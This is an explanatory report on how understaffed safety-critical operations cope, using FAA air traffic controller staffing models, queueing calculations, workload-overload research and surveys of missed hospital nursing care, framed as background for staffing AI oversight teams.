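# Running safety-critical work below design staffing, and what it implies for AI oversight

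## Design staffing, shortages and degraded mode

Organisations that run dangerous operations usually specify how many qualified people the work requires, a number known as design staffing. Air traffic authorities set it for each control tower, and hospitals for each ward. Many organisations run for years with fewer people than this, and on most days nothing visibly goes wrong. Staff make up the difference by postponing some tasks, shortening some checks, merging two jobs into one, or coming in on their days off.

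AI oversight could face the same problem. An AI oversight function consists of the people and tools that test AI models, monitor them in use, investigate incidents and can stop or restrict a model. A company that builds models or a government agency may run one. Like a control tower, it has little influence over how much work arrives, and it cannot quickly produce experienced staff. How would it operate with too few people, and which checks would its staff drop first? Air traffic control and nursing are the place to start because they have dealt with the problem for far longer.

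### How the FAA sets its standard

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is a good first case because it publishes a staffing target and a head count for its individual air traffic facilities. *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (2025), a National Academies report requested by Congress, examines how the agency sets those targets. The FAA's 313 facilities include towers, which handle aircraft on and near a runway, approach control facilities, which handle climbs and descents around a city, and 21 en route centers, which handle aircraft at cruising height. Each facility divides its work into positions, such as ground control. To become a certified professional controller, a person must qualify on every position, one after another, which takes two to three years or more. A certified controller who moves to another facility has to requalify there, which often takes a year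 and a half, so a short-handed tower cannot borrow controllers from the next city for the summer.

No single public document describes the whole calculation, and the National Academies reconstructed it from FAA presentations and memos. FAA analysts use a facility's flights from the past year to estimate how many positions had to be open in every 15-minute period, based on how long a skilled controller working at a normal pace needs for each task. They convert the open positions into eight-hour shifts that follow the rules on meals and breaks, which gives the number of controllers the facility needed on each of the 365 days. They then fit a straight line to those 365 points to relate controllers to flights. They use the line to find the number of controllers needed on the 90th-percentile day, which is busier than nine days in ten, and project that number forward with the FAA's traffic forecast.

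The calculation so far gives the number of people needed at work on one busy day. Nobody works seven days a week, so the analysts multiply that number by an availability factor, which was 1.82 when the committee examined it. A five-day week alone would give a factor of 1.4 (seven days divided by five). Leave, training and other duties away from traffic account for the rest.

Two further calculations guard against a result that is too low. One keeps the average time a controller spends handling traffic at or below five hours per shift: the analysts divide the facility's yearly hours of open positions by 5 × 208, because the average controller works 208 such shifts a year. The other takes an agreed daily minimum, which matters mostly at small facilities, and multiplies it by 1.82. Leaving aside some local adjustments, the facility's standard is the largest of the results:

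$$S = \max\left\{1.82\,N_{90},\ \frac{H}{5 \times 208},\ 1.82\,M\right\}$$

Here $N_{90}$ is the number of controllers needed on the 90th-percentile day, $H$ the yearly hours of open positions and $M$ the daily minimum. As an invented example, a facility that needs 20 controllers on its 90th-percentile day and keeps positions open for 39,000 hours a year would get 36.4 from the peak-day calculation and 37.5 from the five-hour rule, so its standard would be 38. The five-hour rule usually sets the standard at the largest and most complex facilities, as it did for 78% of them in the 2024 plan. The 2024 standards for all facilities added up to 12,242 controllers.

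A fully staffed facility is therefore designed to cover every position on about nine days in ten. On the other 36 or so days of the year, traffic exceeds the plan even if nobody is missing. Nobody has shown that 12,242 is the safe number, either. The National Academies could not validate the standard with the data they had, and the estimates of time per task are old, with those for towers dating from 2008.

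A working group of FAA managers and the controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), built a rival model, originally to decide where to send new graduates and transfers. It starts with a survey of what facility managers need on a typical busy day, then adds time for leave, training and other duties. Its total for 2024 was 14,633, about 20% above the FAA's own. The main dispute is over how much of a controller's paid time goes to things other than handling traffic. The committee thought the union-backed model probably overestimates that time and the traditional model may underestimate it. On balance it preferred the traditional model, partly because the rival cannot forecast needs. NATCA, in *National Academies of Sciences Report Doubles Down on Failed Controller Staffing Model* (2025), called the traditional model the root cause of the staffing crisis.

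In May 2026, the FAA lowered its availability factor from 2.14 to 1.87 and its controller staffing target from 14,633 to 12,563 (*The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026–2028*). It had used the higher target in its two previous workforce plans (Tuquero, 2026, *Did Trump's FAA slash the staffing target for air traffic control?*). Multiplying the old target by 1.87/2.14 gives roughly 12,790, so the change in the availability factor could account for most of the 2,070 drop. The lower target reduced the official shortage by more than half without changing anyone's workload.

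### How hospitals measure the same thing

Nursing has no direct counterpart to the FAA's national staffing standard, and researchers measure staffing with several ratios. Nursing hours per patient day is the number of hours nurses worked on a ward in 24 hours, divided by the number of patients. Patients per nurse measures the workload on a given shift. The fill rate is the share of planned nursing hours that staff worked.

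The ratios can give different impressions of the same night. Suppose a ward with 24 patients plans five nurses on each of two 12-hour shifts. That makes 120 nursing hours, or 5.0 per patient day, and 4.8 patients per nurse. If one night nurse falls ill and no one covers, nursing hours per patient day fall to 4.5 and the day's fill rate to 90%. The shortage looks mild in those figures, but the four nurses on duty that night have six patients each. A fill rate also depends on the plan, so a hospital that plans for too few nurses can report 100%. None of these ratios measures how ill the patients are.

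### The size of the gap

The National Academies found that the FAA's controller workforce shrank by 13% between fiscal 2010 and fiscal 2024, while traffic rose by 4%. Budget cuts, government shutdowns and the pandemic interrupted hiring or training. From 2013 to 2023, the agency hired only about two-thirds of the people it needed according to its own model.

Most of the resulting shortage does not show up in national totals. In fiscal 2024 total staffing was 95% of the traditional standard, within the 10% margin that the FAA has long treated as acceptable. But of the 313 facilities the National Academies tabulated, 95 were more than 10% below standard and 97 were more than 10% above. (The committee's text gives the understaffed share as 31%, but its counts give 30%, and 31% is the overstaffed share.) The understaffed facilities tend to be large and employ 37% of the workforce. Seattle's approach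 control had 67% of its standard staffing, while the tower at Chicago O'Hare had 133%.

Part of the problem, then, is how controllers are distributed, but moving them is slow and mostly voluntary. Since 2016, an average of 218 controllers a year have transferred out of facilities at least 10% over their targets, and only 45 of them went to facilities more than 10% short. The en route centers have no surplus to move, since none is more than 10% above standard.

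By April 2026, according to the FAA, about 11,000 certified controllers were in place, some 12% below the new target. Against the old target the same people would be 25% short. Both baselines circulate in the press; Rogelberg, in *Facing a decadeslong shortage, the FAA has now hired more than 2,000*, put the gap at more than 3,000, which only makes sense against 14,633. The answer also depends on who counts as staff. The FAA's facility head counts for September 2025 allow the comparison:

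| Who counts | Number | Against 12,563 | Against 14,633 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified controllers only | 10,693 | 15% short | 27% short |
| Plus certified controllers requalifying after a move | 11,694 | 7% short | 20% short |
| Plus trainees at facilities | 14,223 | 13% over | 3% short |

The top row makes staffing look worst, and the bottom row makes it look better than it is, because trainees can work alone only on the positions they have already passed. When the FAA announced the plan, it described the 12,563 figure as a number of certified controllers. It also intends to adopt a measure of workforce strength that gives trainees partial credit, which will make fewer facilities look short-staffed.

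The FAA hired 2,235 new trainees in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, the most in its history, though in August the number of certified controllers was still hundreds below target (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Breaks ATC Hiring Record, But More Work Remains*). For that same year, the agency expected to lose 743 students at its academy and 208 trainees at facilities. It forecasts 11,312 certified controllers at the end of fiscal 2028, still 10% under the lowered target.

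The agency hopes to close the remaining gap with better scheduling. Controllers now spend about four hours of an eight-hour shift handling traffic, and the FAA projects that five hours would be enough to meet the target with its current staff. But it has no automated tools for optimising schedules, and Michael McCormick, an aviation academic who helped develop the union-backed model, told Tuquero that the agency would have to bargain with the union over schedule changes. In the meantime, overtime covers much of the gap.

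Canada's shortage is milder. Nav Canada, which runs the country's air navigation system, had just over 2,100 controllers in November 2026, about 170 (roughly 7%) short of its target, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Air traffic controller shortage persists* (2026). Nav Canada's chief executive called the shortage a global problem.

### Chronic shortage, surge and degraded mode

A chronic shortage is staffing that stays below design for months or years, as the FAA's clearly has. A single short shift is a smaller problem, as when one controller falls ill, a colleague comes in, and the roster is full again the next day. A surge is a temporary rise in demand beyond what managers planned for the available staff to handle, such as a holiday rush or a storm that pushes traffic into a neighbouring sector.

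A surge and a chronic shortage can feel identical during a single shift, because in both cases there is more work than the people present can comfortably do. After a surge, staff can catch up on whatever they put off, but in a chronic shortage the following week is short-staffed too. Training also suffers, because certified controllers have to provide it on the job, during the same hours they are needed for traffic. A chronic shortage also lowers the workload at which a surge begins, so a facility with two-thirds of its standard staffing may run out of people on a day with ordinary traffic.

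Degraded mode means continuing to operate with reduced staff, equipment or procedures, and so with less margin for error. An operation can instead stop altogether, as in November 2026, when a technical failure led to a nationwide ground stop of nearly five hours (Skinner, *FAA Upgrade Called 'Absolute Failure' During Nationwide Ground Stop Hearing*). A middle option is to slow down. According to the National Academies, when the FAA has too few controllers for the traffic, its policy is to limit flights to what they can handle safely. If the limit matches the staff exactly, the shortage delays passengers but doesn't reduce the margin. The margin shrinks when the remaining people can keep up with the work only by giving something up, perhaps a second person's check or a proper rest.

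Lost margin seldom ends in a crash, so safety investigators also look for it in near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. In the air, pilots can report a near midair collision when two aircraft pass within 500 feet of each other. On the ground the corresponding event is a runway incursion, the incorrect presence of an aircraft, vehicle or person on a runway. The FAA grades incursions by severity, in categories that the National Academies reproduce:

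- **A:** a serious incident in which the parties narrowly avoided a collision.
- **B:** separation shrinks and a collision is a significant possibility, so that someone may have to react at once.
- **C:** there is ample time or distance to avoid a collision.
- **D:** something is on the runway that should not be there, with no immediate consequence for safety.

A lone maintenance truck on an empty runway would be a Category D incursion. Categories A and B, which cover incursions that could have ended in a fatal crash, make up less than 1% of the total, so even a national count of them is small and can change a lot from year to year by chance.

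## What people do when work exceeds capacity

When a team loses a tenth of its people, the wait for its service can become several times longer. How much longer depends on utilisation, which is the work arriving per hour divided by the work the staff can complete per hour.

Suppose a team reviews cases that arrive at an average rate of 51 an hour, and each case takes a reviewer ten minutes on average. One reviewer completes six cases an hour, so ten reviewers can complete 60, and their utilisation is 51/60, or 85%. To calculate the wait, assume that cases arrive at random, independently of one another, and that handling times follow an exponential distribution, in which most cases are quicker than average and a few take very long. Cases wait in a single line, none drops out, and the next free reviewer takes the one at the front. The average wait before a reviewer starts on a case is then

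$$W = \frac{C}{c\mu - \lambda}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the number of cases arriving per hour, $c$ the number of reviewers, and $\mu$ the number of cases one reviewer completes per hour. $C$ is the chance that every reviewer is busy when a new case arrives, given by the Erlang C formula.

With ten reviewers, the chance that all of them are busy when a case arrives is 53%, and the team can handle nine more cases an hour than it receives. The average wait is 0.53/9 of an hour, or about 3.5 minutes. Losing one reviewer, 10% of the staff, raises the chance that everyone is busy to 82% and has a larger effect on spare capacity, which falls by two-thirds to three cases an hour. The average wait becomes 0.82/3 of an hour, or about 16 minutes.

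| Reviewers | Minutes per case | Cases accepted per hour | Utilisation | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 51 | 85% | 3.5 minutes |
| 9 | 10 | 51 | 94% | 16 minutes |
| 8 | 10 | 51 | 106% | keeps growing |
| 8 | 8 | 51 | 85% | 3.8 minutes |
| 8 | 10 | 41 | 85% | 5 minutes |

Cases wait even though the ten reviewers are idle 15% of the time, because idle minutes in a quiet spell can't be used on cases that arrive later in a busy one. If cases arrived at even intervals and each took exactly ten minutes, nine reviewers could handle them with no waiting.

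Eight reviewers can complete only 48 cases an hour, so the backlog grows by three an hour. After an eight-hour shift, 24 cases are left over, and clearing them would take each reviewer half an hour of overtime every day. Without overtime, the team can stop the backlog growing by cutting the time spent on each case to below about 9.4 minutes or by turning away slightly more than three cases an hour. Reviewers would then be busy almost all the time, and cases would wait very long. To get back to 85% utilisation, the team has to spend eight minutes on each case or turn away about ten an hour.

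The exact waits depend on the assumptions, but eight people cannot complete 51 ten-minute cases in an hour, however the cases arrive, so somebody has to change how the work gets done.

### Working faster, for a while

The formula also assumes that reviewers keep the same pace however long the queue gets. Most research on hospital queues made the same assumption until *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety* (Kc and Terwiesch, 2009) tested it at a large US teaching hospital. The study covered two very different jobs, moving patients between departments and caring for heart and chest surgery patients.

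The first job analysed was moving patients, with about 17,000 trips by porters that took 13 minutes on average. When load (the share of porters who were busy) rose by 20%, trips got about 3% faster. Porters can't save time by leaving a patient halfway, so they were moving faster. They also tired, and when load had run ten percentage points above its expected level for four hours, the next trip took about 0.9% longer. The hospital kept no usable record of porters' mistakes, such as taking someone to the wrong place, so it is unknown whether the extra speed led to more of them.

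The surgical data covered 2,740 patients from 2003 to 2006, with load measured as the share of the unit's beds that were full. A 10% rise in load was associated with a stay about 20% shorter, a cut of more than two days from an average of 13. That figure is shaky, because the effect is little more than a quarter as large in one of the paper's three regressions, and a separate estimate puts the early discharge at 0.7 days. In every estimate, though, patients went home sooner when the unit was fuller.

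Lasting pressure had the opposite effect. Kc and Terwiesch defined overwork as load above the expected level over a preceding period, which was a week for the surgical unit. One percentage point of overwork lengthened the average stay by about 2%, or six hours. Together, their two main coefficients imply that if the unit went from 78% full, its average, to 86% full, stays would at first become about 18% shorter. After a week at that level, overwork would lengthen them by about 20%, cancelling nearly all of that reduction.

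A 10-percentage-point increase in overwork, which is large for this unit, was also associated with an estimated 2.2-percentage-point rise in the in-hospital death rate, from an average of 6.8%. The estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 90% higher odds of death. High load without overwork had no statistically significant effect on deaths in hospital, and neither load nor overwork had a significant direct effect on deaths in the 30 days after discharge. Leaving a day early raised the odds of dying in those 30 days by 14%, but such deaths were so rare that this meant fewer than one extra death per 1,000 patients.

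The study has two limits that matter for understaffing. Kc and Terwiesch counted full beds and did not observe how many staff came to work each day. They also defined overwork as load above the expected level, so a unit that had been overloaded for years would show little overwork, because heavy load would have become the expected level.

*Past the Point of Speeding Up*, a later study by Berry Jaeker and Tucker, found a more complicated, N-shaped relationship between a hospital's occupancy and its patients' length of stay. Stays lengthen as the hospital fills, shorten as staff hurry patients through, and lengthen again once staff can no longer compensate by working harder. Relying on staff to speed up may therefore fail when the hospital is very full, which is when managers need it most. Berry Jaeker and Tucker estimated that bringing in flexible staff at high occupancy could have saved the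 hospitals they studied up to $138 million over 23 months.

### Miller's list of responses

Speeding up is one response among several. In 1960 the American psychologist James G. Miller listed ways that people and other systems respond to more information than they can process. They include omission (ignoring some of the input), error (processing it wrongly), queueing, filtering (dealing with some kinds of input and neglecting others), approximation (giving a less precise answer) and multiple channels (spreading the input over several people or pathways). The most extreme is escape (abandoning the task).

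The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel (2019) adapted the list in *Invisible Trade-offs and Visible Consequences*, an article for a magazine on air traffic safety. He dropped error and replaced multiple channels with decentralisation, which means getting help from other people or machines. In his rough order, people first look at everything more superficially. If that is not enough, they filter, and then sort what remains into cruder categories such as "safe" and "risky". They put items aside for later while they still hope to catch up, and omit them once they see they won't. This order is plausible, but Hollnagel cites no test of it.

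The eight reviewers could use most of these responses, with different effects on their backlog. Approximation shortens the time per case, filtering and omission reduce the number of cases, and decentralisation adds capacity. Queueing only postpones cases, which suits a surge, but in a chronic shortage the backlog keeps growing. A team that begins by queueing will eventually have to do something else as well, and if nobody decides what, the oldest or least noticeable cases may never get done.

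Miller also proposed that as input to a system rises, output at first keeps pace, then levels off at the system's capacity, and finally falls. He believed this held for cells, individuals, groups and whole societies, and complained that none of the more than a thousand articles he had reviewed connected these levels.

*A Revised Approach to the Problem of Information Overload* (Taylor, 1971), written for Canada's Department of Communications, reviews the evidence, some of which fits well. When experimenters sent electrical pulses into a cat's nerve cell at up to 28 a second, the cell fired once for each pulse. At 42 a second it fired for every other pulse and at 91 for every fourth, which is omission at the level of a single cell. People who had to respond to numerals on a screen made more errors as the numerals came faster, until the amount of information they passed on correctly began to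 fall. In 1959 the American Stock Exchange's order-processing system broke down after orders suddenly quadrupled.

Other results fit less well with the idea that people have a fixed capacity for information. If they did, adding more possible signals should slow them down just as a faster pace does, but in some experiments it made no difference. In another, people at first responded more slowly with four possible lights than with two, but the difference disappeared with enough practice, so capacity seems to depend heavily on training.

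Taylor also reports the psychologist Donald Laming's objection to the theory itself. Miller borrowed the idea of capacity from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, where it means the highest rate at which a channel can carry messages almost without error, given the best possible code and as much time as the coding needs. Someone who must answer each signal before the next one arrives has neither. That person's performance does collapse, but this doesn't show that the signals exceeded a capacity in Shannon's sense, so Miller's explanation doesn't work.

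*Coping with Information Load* (Rudd and Rudd, 1986) reviewed later tests and found mixed results. Some groups made worse decisions when information came faster, others made better ones, and in some experiments output levelled off without falling. Most studies of clinical psychologists found that extra information either improved the accuracy of their judgements or made no difference, though the psychologists had no explicit time limit. Rudd and Rudd also pointed out that many of the early experiments forced people to take in a fixed amount of information at a fixed pace. Participants couldn't filter it or set any of it aside, so these experiments showed how people perform when they can't use most of the responses on Miller's list.

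### Protecting the main task

Air traffic controllers have some freedom to change how they work as traffic increases. The French ergonomist Jean-Claude Sperandio described a loop in *Regulation of Working Methods as a Function of Work-Load Among Air Traffic Controllers* (1978). The controller's method helps determine the workload, and when the workload rises, the controller switches to a method that takes less effort. In Sperandio's studies, controllers considered fewer variables for each aircraft as traffic increased.

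A controller with three arriving aircraft, for example, might consider each one's speed, rate of descent and shortest path to the runway. The same controller with eight aircraft might put them all on one standard path at one speed. Each flight then takes a little longer, but the controller has far less to work out. In Miller's terms this is approximation, though it is practised and orderly. Because controllers can simplify their methods in this way, twice the traffic need not mean twice the effort, so the number of aircraft is a poor measure of how hard a controller is working. Sperandio's finding is about methods, however, and does not show how much safety margin is lost with each variable that a controller stops considering.

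The British psychologist Robert Hockey developed a more general account of what people protect under pressure and what they sacrifice to do so. According to *Compensatory Control Model*, a page of online study notes from 1cademy, people perform well-practised tasks more or less automatically while demands are low. When demands exceed what this automatic level can handle, a higher level of control mobilises extra effort. While it lasts, this effort protects the main task, but people neglect secondary tasks, take shortcuts, and end the day exhausted. Under long stress, the effort can run out.

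If Hockey is right, a shortage shows up last in the main task. A manager who counts landings or completed cases will see steady performance while staff use up their reserves and let smaller duties slip. Two hospital findings fit this. Surgical patients in the study by Kc and Terwiesch left sooner when the unit was busy, but this effect faded as the pressure continued. Powell, Savin and Savva (2012), in *Physician Workload and Hospital Reimbursement*, found that overworked doctors in a trauma department brought in less revenue per patient. They traced this to a lower share of patients recorded as severe cases, for whom the hospital could charge more. One possible explanation is that busy doctors kept up patient care but did less thorough paperwork.

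Direct tests of the theory are harder to interpret. Hockey and colleagues followed three Russian cosmonauts through a long period of isolation and tested them on a computer simulation of a flight on the Mir space station. Performance dipped at times but mostly stayed acceptable, though the study was small and included no emergencies. The theory is also difficult to refute because it can attribute success on the main task to effort and failure to effort running out. A convincing test has to measure effort or performance on secondary tasks separately.

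Efficient ways of working can also introduce errors. In a laboratory simulation reported in *Operator Strategies Under Varying Conditions of Workload* (Arnegard, 1991), people gradually developed a strategy that let them handle high workloads more efficiently, but it was associated with errors of complacency.

### Which task people neglect

Hockey's account works well when everyone agrees which task is the main one. But in a control tower or on a ward, people often have several urgent tasks and can attend to only one. Choosing the wrong one has contributed to fatal aviation accidents. The crew of a Lockheed L-1011 airliner became so absorbed in a possible landing gear fault that they stopped monitoring their altitude, and the aircraft crashed into the Everglades. In another accident, an overloaded controller forgot to move a waiting aircraft off an active runway.

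*Discrete task switching in overload* (Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria, 2015) cites the two accidents and offers a model of how people make such choices. In this model, someone busy with one task repeatedly decides, usually without much thought, whether to continue or switch to a waiting task. A waiting task is more attractive if it is easy, interesting, high in priority or salient, as when an alarm draws attention to it. Wickens and colleagues combined the results of 31 experiments to estimate how strong these influences are.

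The firmest finding is that people tend to stay with their current task. Across 25 estimates, they continued with it about 60% of the time (95% confidence interval 58% to 62%). Many of these experiments instructed people to switch half the time, and they still switched less often than that. When people chose between an easier and a harder task, they picked the easier one 63% of the time across 11 experiments, give or take five percentage points.

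The evidence on priority is much thinner. Wickens and colleagues found three studies:

- Drivers who were dialling a phone, and had instructions to put driving first, favoured steering over dialling by about two to one.
- In a flight simulator, a task's priority affected how long pilots stayed with it once they had turned to it, but not necessarily whether they turned to it at all.
- Gutzwiller, Wickens and Clegg (2014), in *Workload overload modeling*, let people switch freely among four simulated cockpit tasks, and priority had only a small effect on their choices.

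In three further experiments with the same set of tasks, people chose an easy, salient task over one they rated as more interesting and more important. In a later replication with eye tracking added, priority had little or no effect. Reminders seem to have a larger effect. In one study of interruptions in real work, people were 28% more likely to return to a task when they had a visual reminder of it.

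The model has changed as results have come in. In the 2015 version, the difficulty of the current task did not affect whether people left it. By 2016, the model predicted that people avoid starting a hard task but are less likely to leave one once they have begun (Wickens, Gutzwiller and colleagues, *Time Sharing Between Robotics and Process Control*). That would help explain the crew over the Everglades. *The Status of the Strategic Task Overload Model (STOM) for Predicting Multi-Task Management* (Wickens and Gutzwiller, 2017) concluded that support for the model was accumulating, but that new uncertainties were appearing too.

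Most of this research took place in laboratories, and much of it concerned choices that people make within about a second. Many of the experiments gave people two tasks they could not do at once and recorded which they chose, without truly overloading anyone. It is an open question whether the same preferences determine which work a tired inspector postpones until later in the week.

### Where the theories disagree

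Researchers disagree most about how much a task's importance affects whether overloaded people keep doing it. Hockey and Sperandio describe people who keep the essential part of the job going and cut back on the rest. Wickens and colleagues describe people who drift towards whatever is easy or demands attention, and whom importance influences only fairly weakly. If Hockey and Sperandio are right, managers of a short-handed team can protect a critical check by making sure everyone knows it is critical. But if Wickens and colleagues are right, a hard, dull check that doesn't demand attention will be neglected even when everyone agrees it matters, unless somebody schedules it or attaches a reminder.

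The difference may be partly due to who the participants were. Sperandio studied trained controllers doing their own job, where a missed conflict between two aircraft could kill people. Most participants in the switching experiments were doing artificial tasks that an experimenter had labelled as important. Wickens and colleagues note that experts' eye movements are closer to the ideal pattern than those of less skilled people, so experience may make people give more weight to priority. But the L-1011 crew were professionals too, so experience probably helps most with familiar kinds of overload and less with a fault that nobody has seen before.

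The theories also differ on what happens to output. Miller expected it to fall once input goes far enough past capacity. Sperandio's controllers postponed that point by simplifying their methods, and Hockey would expect performance on the main task to hold up until effort runs out. The hospital studies come closest to a test in real work, and they suggest that output depends on how long the load lasts as well as how heavy it is. Staff can take on more work for hours or days, but then the gain in output begins to shrink.

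Even there, the longest period of pressure that Kc and Terwiesch measured was a week, while a chronic shortage can last for years. Over that time, an emergency shortcut can become the normal way of doing the job, and new staff may never learn the full procedure. Research on missed care, the nursing tasks that staff omit or delay, is closer to these conditions because many of the wards studied are short of nurses most of the time.

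## Which tasks hospital nurses leave undone

Nurses on an understaffed ward will probably still take patients' blood pressure, but they may not find time to help patients out of bed for a walk. Nurses in many countries report a similar order when researchers ask which tasks they leave undone. Missed care is therefore probably the best-measured example of how overstretched staff choose what to drop. It includes care given late, such as a pill that came an hour late, as well as care never given.

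### How researchers measure missed care

Most of the evidence comes from questionnaires. *Cross-Cultural Adaptation and Preliminary Psychometric Evaluation of the Romanian Version* (Balasa Virzob, Fizedean and colleagues, 2026) groups them into three main families. The most widely used is the MISSCARE Survey. The first part of its 2019 revision lists 25 nursing activities, and nurses rate how often the staff on their unit, including themselves, miss each one, from "never" to "always". The second part lists 22 possible reasons for missed care, which nurses rate by importance.

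The Basel Extent of Rationing of Nursing Care (BERNCA) treats omissions as rationing, in which nurses without enough time for everything decide which care patients will go without. The third family, Tasks Undone, is simpler. *What impact does nursing care left undone have on patient outcomes?* describes a version in which nurses tick which of 13 activities they had no time for on their last shift.

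The results depend heavily on what researchers count as missed. The Romanian and South Korean studies described below counted a task if nurses said staff missed it at least occasionally, while *Missed Nursing Care in Neonatal Intensive Care Units* counted it even if they said "rarely". Almost all nurses say yes when researchers ask whether they left anything unfinished, including between 95% and 98% in the four countries covered by *Unfinished nursing care in four central European countries*.

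These percentages are shares of nurses, not of tasks. If 46% of nurses report that patients miss walks, patients may be missing a tenth of their walks or most of them.

### What nurses report

*Missed Care Prevalence and Associated Factors in Acute Care Settings* (Sarpong, Gent and colleagues, 2026) combined 44 surveys of hospital nurses published up to 2022 and estimated how many nurses report missing each of ten tasks. The table shows these estimates beside results from a South Korean survey reported in *Association between nurse turnover and missed nursing care in acute care hospitals* (Bae, 2025).

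| Task | 44 surveys combined | South Korea, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Helping patients walk (ambulation) | 45.8% | 59.0% |
| Mouth care | 35.9% | 48.9% |
| Emotional support | 33.2% | 50.5% |
| Bathing | 30.8% | 51.2% |
| Feeding | 30.0% | 26.3% |
| Medication | 28.5% | 16.7% |
| Documentation | 26.9% | 35.9% |
| Hand washing | 18.2% | 24.2% |
| Discharge planning | 17.8% | 11.6% |
| Vital signs | 10.5% | 10.5% |

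The combined figures are averages of very different results. I², which estimates how much of the variation between studies reflects real differences rather than chance, was above 99% for all ten tasks. This is unsurprising, since the studies used different questionnaires, kinds of hospital and cut-offs. For walking, the combined estimate is 46%, but an Italian study that Balasa Virzob and colleagues cite found 75%.

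Some of the confidence intervals also look wrong. Sarpong and colleagues give an interval of 37% to 55% for walking but 27% to 27% for documentation, although the results for documentation varied just as much between studies. The order of neighbouring tasks in the table is therefore unreliable. The gap between walking and vital signs is much larger, and it also appears within individual surveys.

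In Bae's survey, about 195 nurses from 35 hospitals rated the activities. They most often reported missing turning patients every two hours to prevent pressure sores (64%). They least often reported missing monitoring patients' fluid intake and output (6%) and checking blood glucose (9%). About a third of the nurses answered "not applicable" for bathing, mouth care and feeding, probably because relatives often do these jobs in South Korean hospitals. Bae left those answers out of the percentages, so the 51% figure for bathing covers only nurses who considered it part of their work.

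Bae's results on staffing are less clear. More than 80% of the nurses called their staffing insufficient, but they did not report significantly more missed care than the others after Bae adjusted for workload and other factors. Units that had lost 15% to 22% of their nurses in six months reported more missed care than units that had lost none, but units with higher turnover did not.

Balasa Virzob and colleagues found a similar order in August 2026 at a hospital in Timișoara, Romania, where 266 of 487 nurses answered. Walking patients was again the task nurses most often reported missing (55%), followed by bathing (37%), turning (37%) and mouth care (35%). Glucose checks (6%), wound care (7%) and vital signs (9%) were among the tasks least often reported missed. The most common reason was a lack of assistants or clerical staff, which 85% of nurses rated as moderate or significant, followed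 by unexpected increases in patient numbers or severity of illness (84%) and a general staff shortage (83%).

After the Romanian survey closed, the researchers learned that some nurses had filled it in while in groups with colleagues. Only 200 of the 266 sets of answers were unique. Removing the duplicates changed no task's figure by more than 3.5 percentage points, but it doesn't correct for colleagues who talked and then gave slightly different answers.

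Pragosa, Roque and colleagues analysed surveys of Portuguese emergency nurses from 2018 and 2022 (*Nursing Practice Environments and Professional and Care-Related Outcomes in Portuguese Emergency Services*, 2026). The questions about missed care went only to nurses who said their work resembled that of an inpatient ward, 189 in 2018 and 209 in 2022. Only about 6% to 7% of these nurses had finished everything on their last shift. On average, the nurses left 5.4 of the 13 listed activities undone in 2018 and 5.9 in 2022.

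In both years the most commonly missed activities included comforting patients, teaching them and their families, mouth care, care planning and documentation. In 2022 they also included adequate patient surveillance, which is how nurses notice that a patient is getting worse and needs help. Different people answered in the two years, and Pragosa and colleagues warn against reading the differences as a change over time. In the Romanian hospital, surveillance of confused patients was one of the least missed tasks, at 10%.

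### What electronic records show

When asked about missed care, nurses may forget what they missed or prefer not to admit it. Nurses who feel overworked may also report both worse staffing and more missed care, which would make the link between the two look stronger than it is. Redfern, Griffiths and colleagues avoided these problems by using electronic records from 32 medical and surgical wards of one English hospital, from April 2012 to March 2015 (*The association between nurse staffing levels and the timeliness of vital signs*, 2019).

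Nurses in this hospital entered patients' vital signs, such as pulse and blood pressure, on hand-held devices at the bedside. More abnormal readings produced a higher National Early Warning Score, which determined when the next check was due. Patients who scored 0 needed a check every 12 hours, those who scored 2 every six hours, and those who scored 6 or more at least every four hours.

Redfern and colleagues called a check delayed if it was overdue by more than a third of the planned interval, and missed if overdue by more than two-thirds. A check due after 60 minutes counted as delayed after 80 minutes and as missed after 100. A "missed" check may therefore have been done, but so late that it was closer to when the next one was due.

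Nurses missed 17% of 2.9 million sets of vital signs and delayed 31% (including the missed ones). For the sickest patients, those with scores above 5, they missed 44% and delayed 54%.

The definition of a missed check makes shorter schedules harder to meet, so more missed checks among the sickest patients doesn't necessarily mean that nurses neglected them. A patient on a 12-hour schedule can go 20 hours before a check counts as missed, while a sicker patient on a four-hour schedule can go only 6 hours and 40 minutes. A nurse who checked both every seven hours would miss every check on the sicker patient and none on the other. The sickest patients may therefore have had more checks than anyone else, though often fewer than the hospital's protocol required.

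Higher staffing was associated with slightly fewer missed checks. Each extra hour of registered nurse time per patient per day was associated with 1.7% fewer missed checks. An extra hour from assistants, who had no formal training requirements, was associated with 4.6% fewer. Among the sickest patients, an extra registered nurse hour was associated with 1.8% fewer missed checks, but extra assistant hours made no difference.

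Checks on the sickest patients depended on registered nurse staffing about as much as other checks did, which suggests that registered nurses didn't prioritize them on short-staffed days. These checks did hold up when assistants were scarce, perhaps because registered nurses did most of them themselves, but the records of who took each reading were too unreliable to tell.

All these effects are small in absolute terms. Wards averaged 4.75 registered nurse hours per patient per day, so adding an hour would increase staffing by about a fifth, but it would lower the share of missed checks among the sickest patients only from 44% to about 43%. Differences between wards were far larger. The share of all checks missed ranged from 5.5% on a surgical high-care ward to 45% on a neurological rehabilitation ward.

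Redfern and colleagues concluded that most late checks had causes other than the number of staff. Nurses may have used their own judgement about how often a patient needed checking, since the prescribed intervals rest on expert opinion rather than direct evidence. They may also have let patients sleep, or found them away having a scan. But the analysis relied largely on differences between better- and worse-staffed days. If nurses had learned during years of shortage to treat the schedule as optional, they might have done so on well-staffed days too, and the study would have understated the effect of staffing.

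Vital signs are among the tasks that nurses least often report missing in surveys, but this hospital's records show that about one set in six was missed. The two figures measure different things, but a low ranking in the surveys doesn't necessarily mean that nurses do the task on time.

In a companion study of the same wards, *Nurses' 12-hour shifts and missed or delayed vital signs observations*, Dall'Ora, Griffiths and colleagues (2019) examined whether long shifts delayed checks on the sickest patients. Delayed checks would be about 5% more common if assistants worked all their hours, rather than none, in shifts of at least 12 hours. (The article attributes the 5% to each additional 1% of hours, which is impossible because going from none to all would then multiply delays more than a hundredfold.) The increase in delayed checks was only just statistically significant, and the effect on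 missed checks was not significant. Long shifts by registered nurses had no significant effect on delayed or missed checks.

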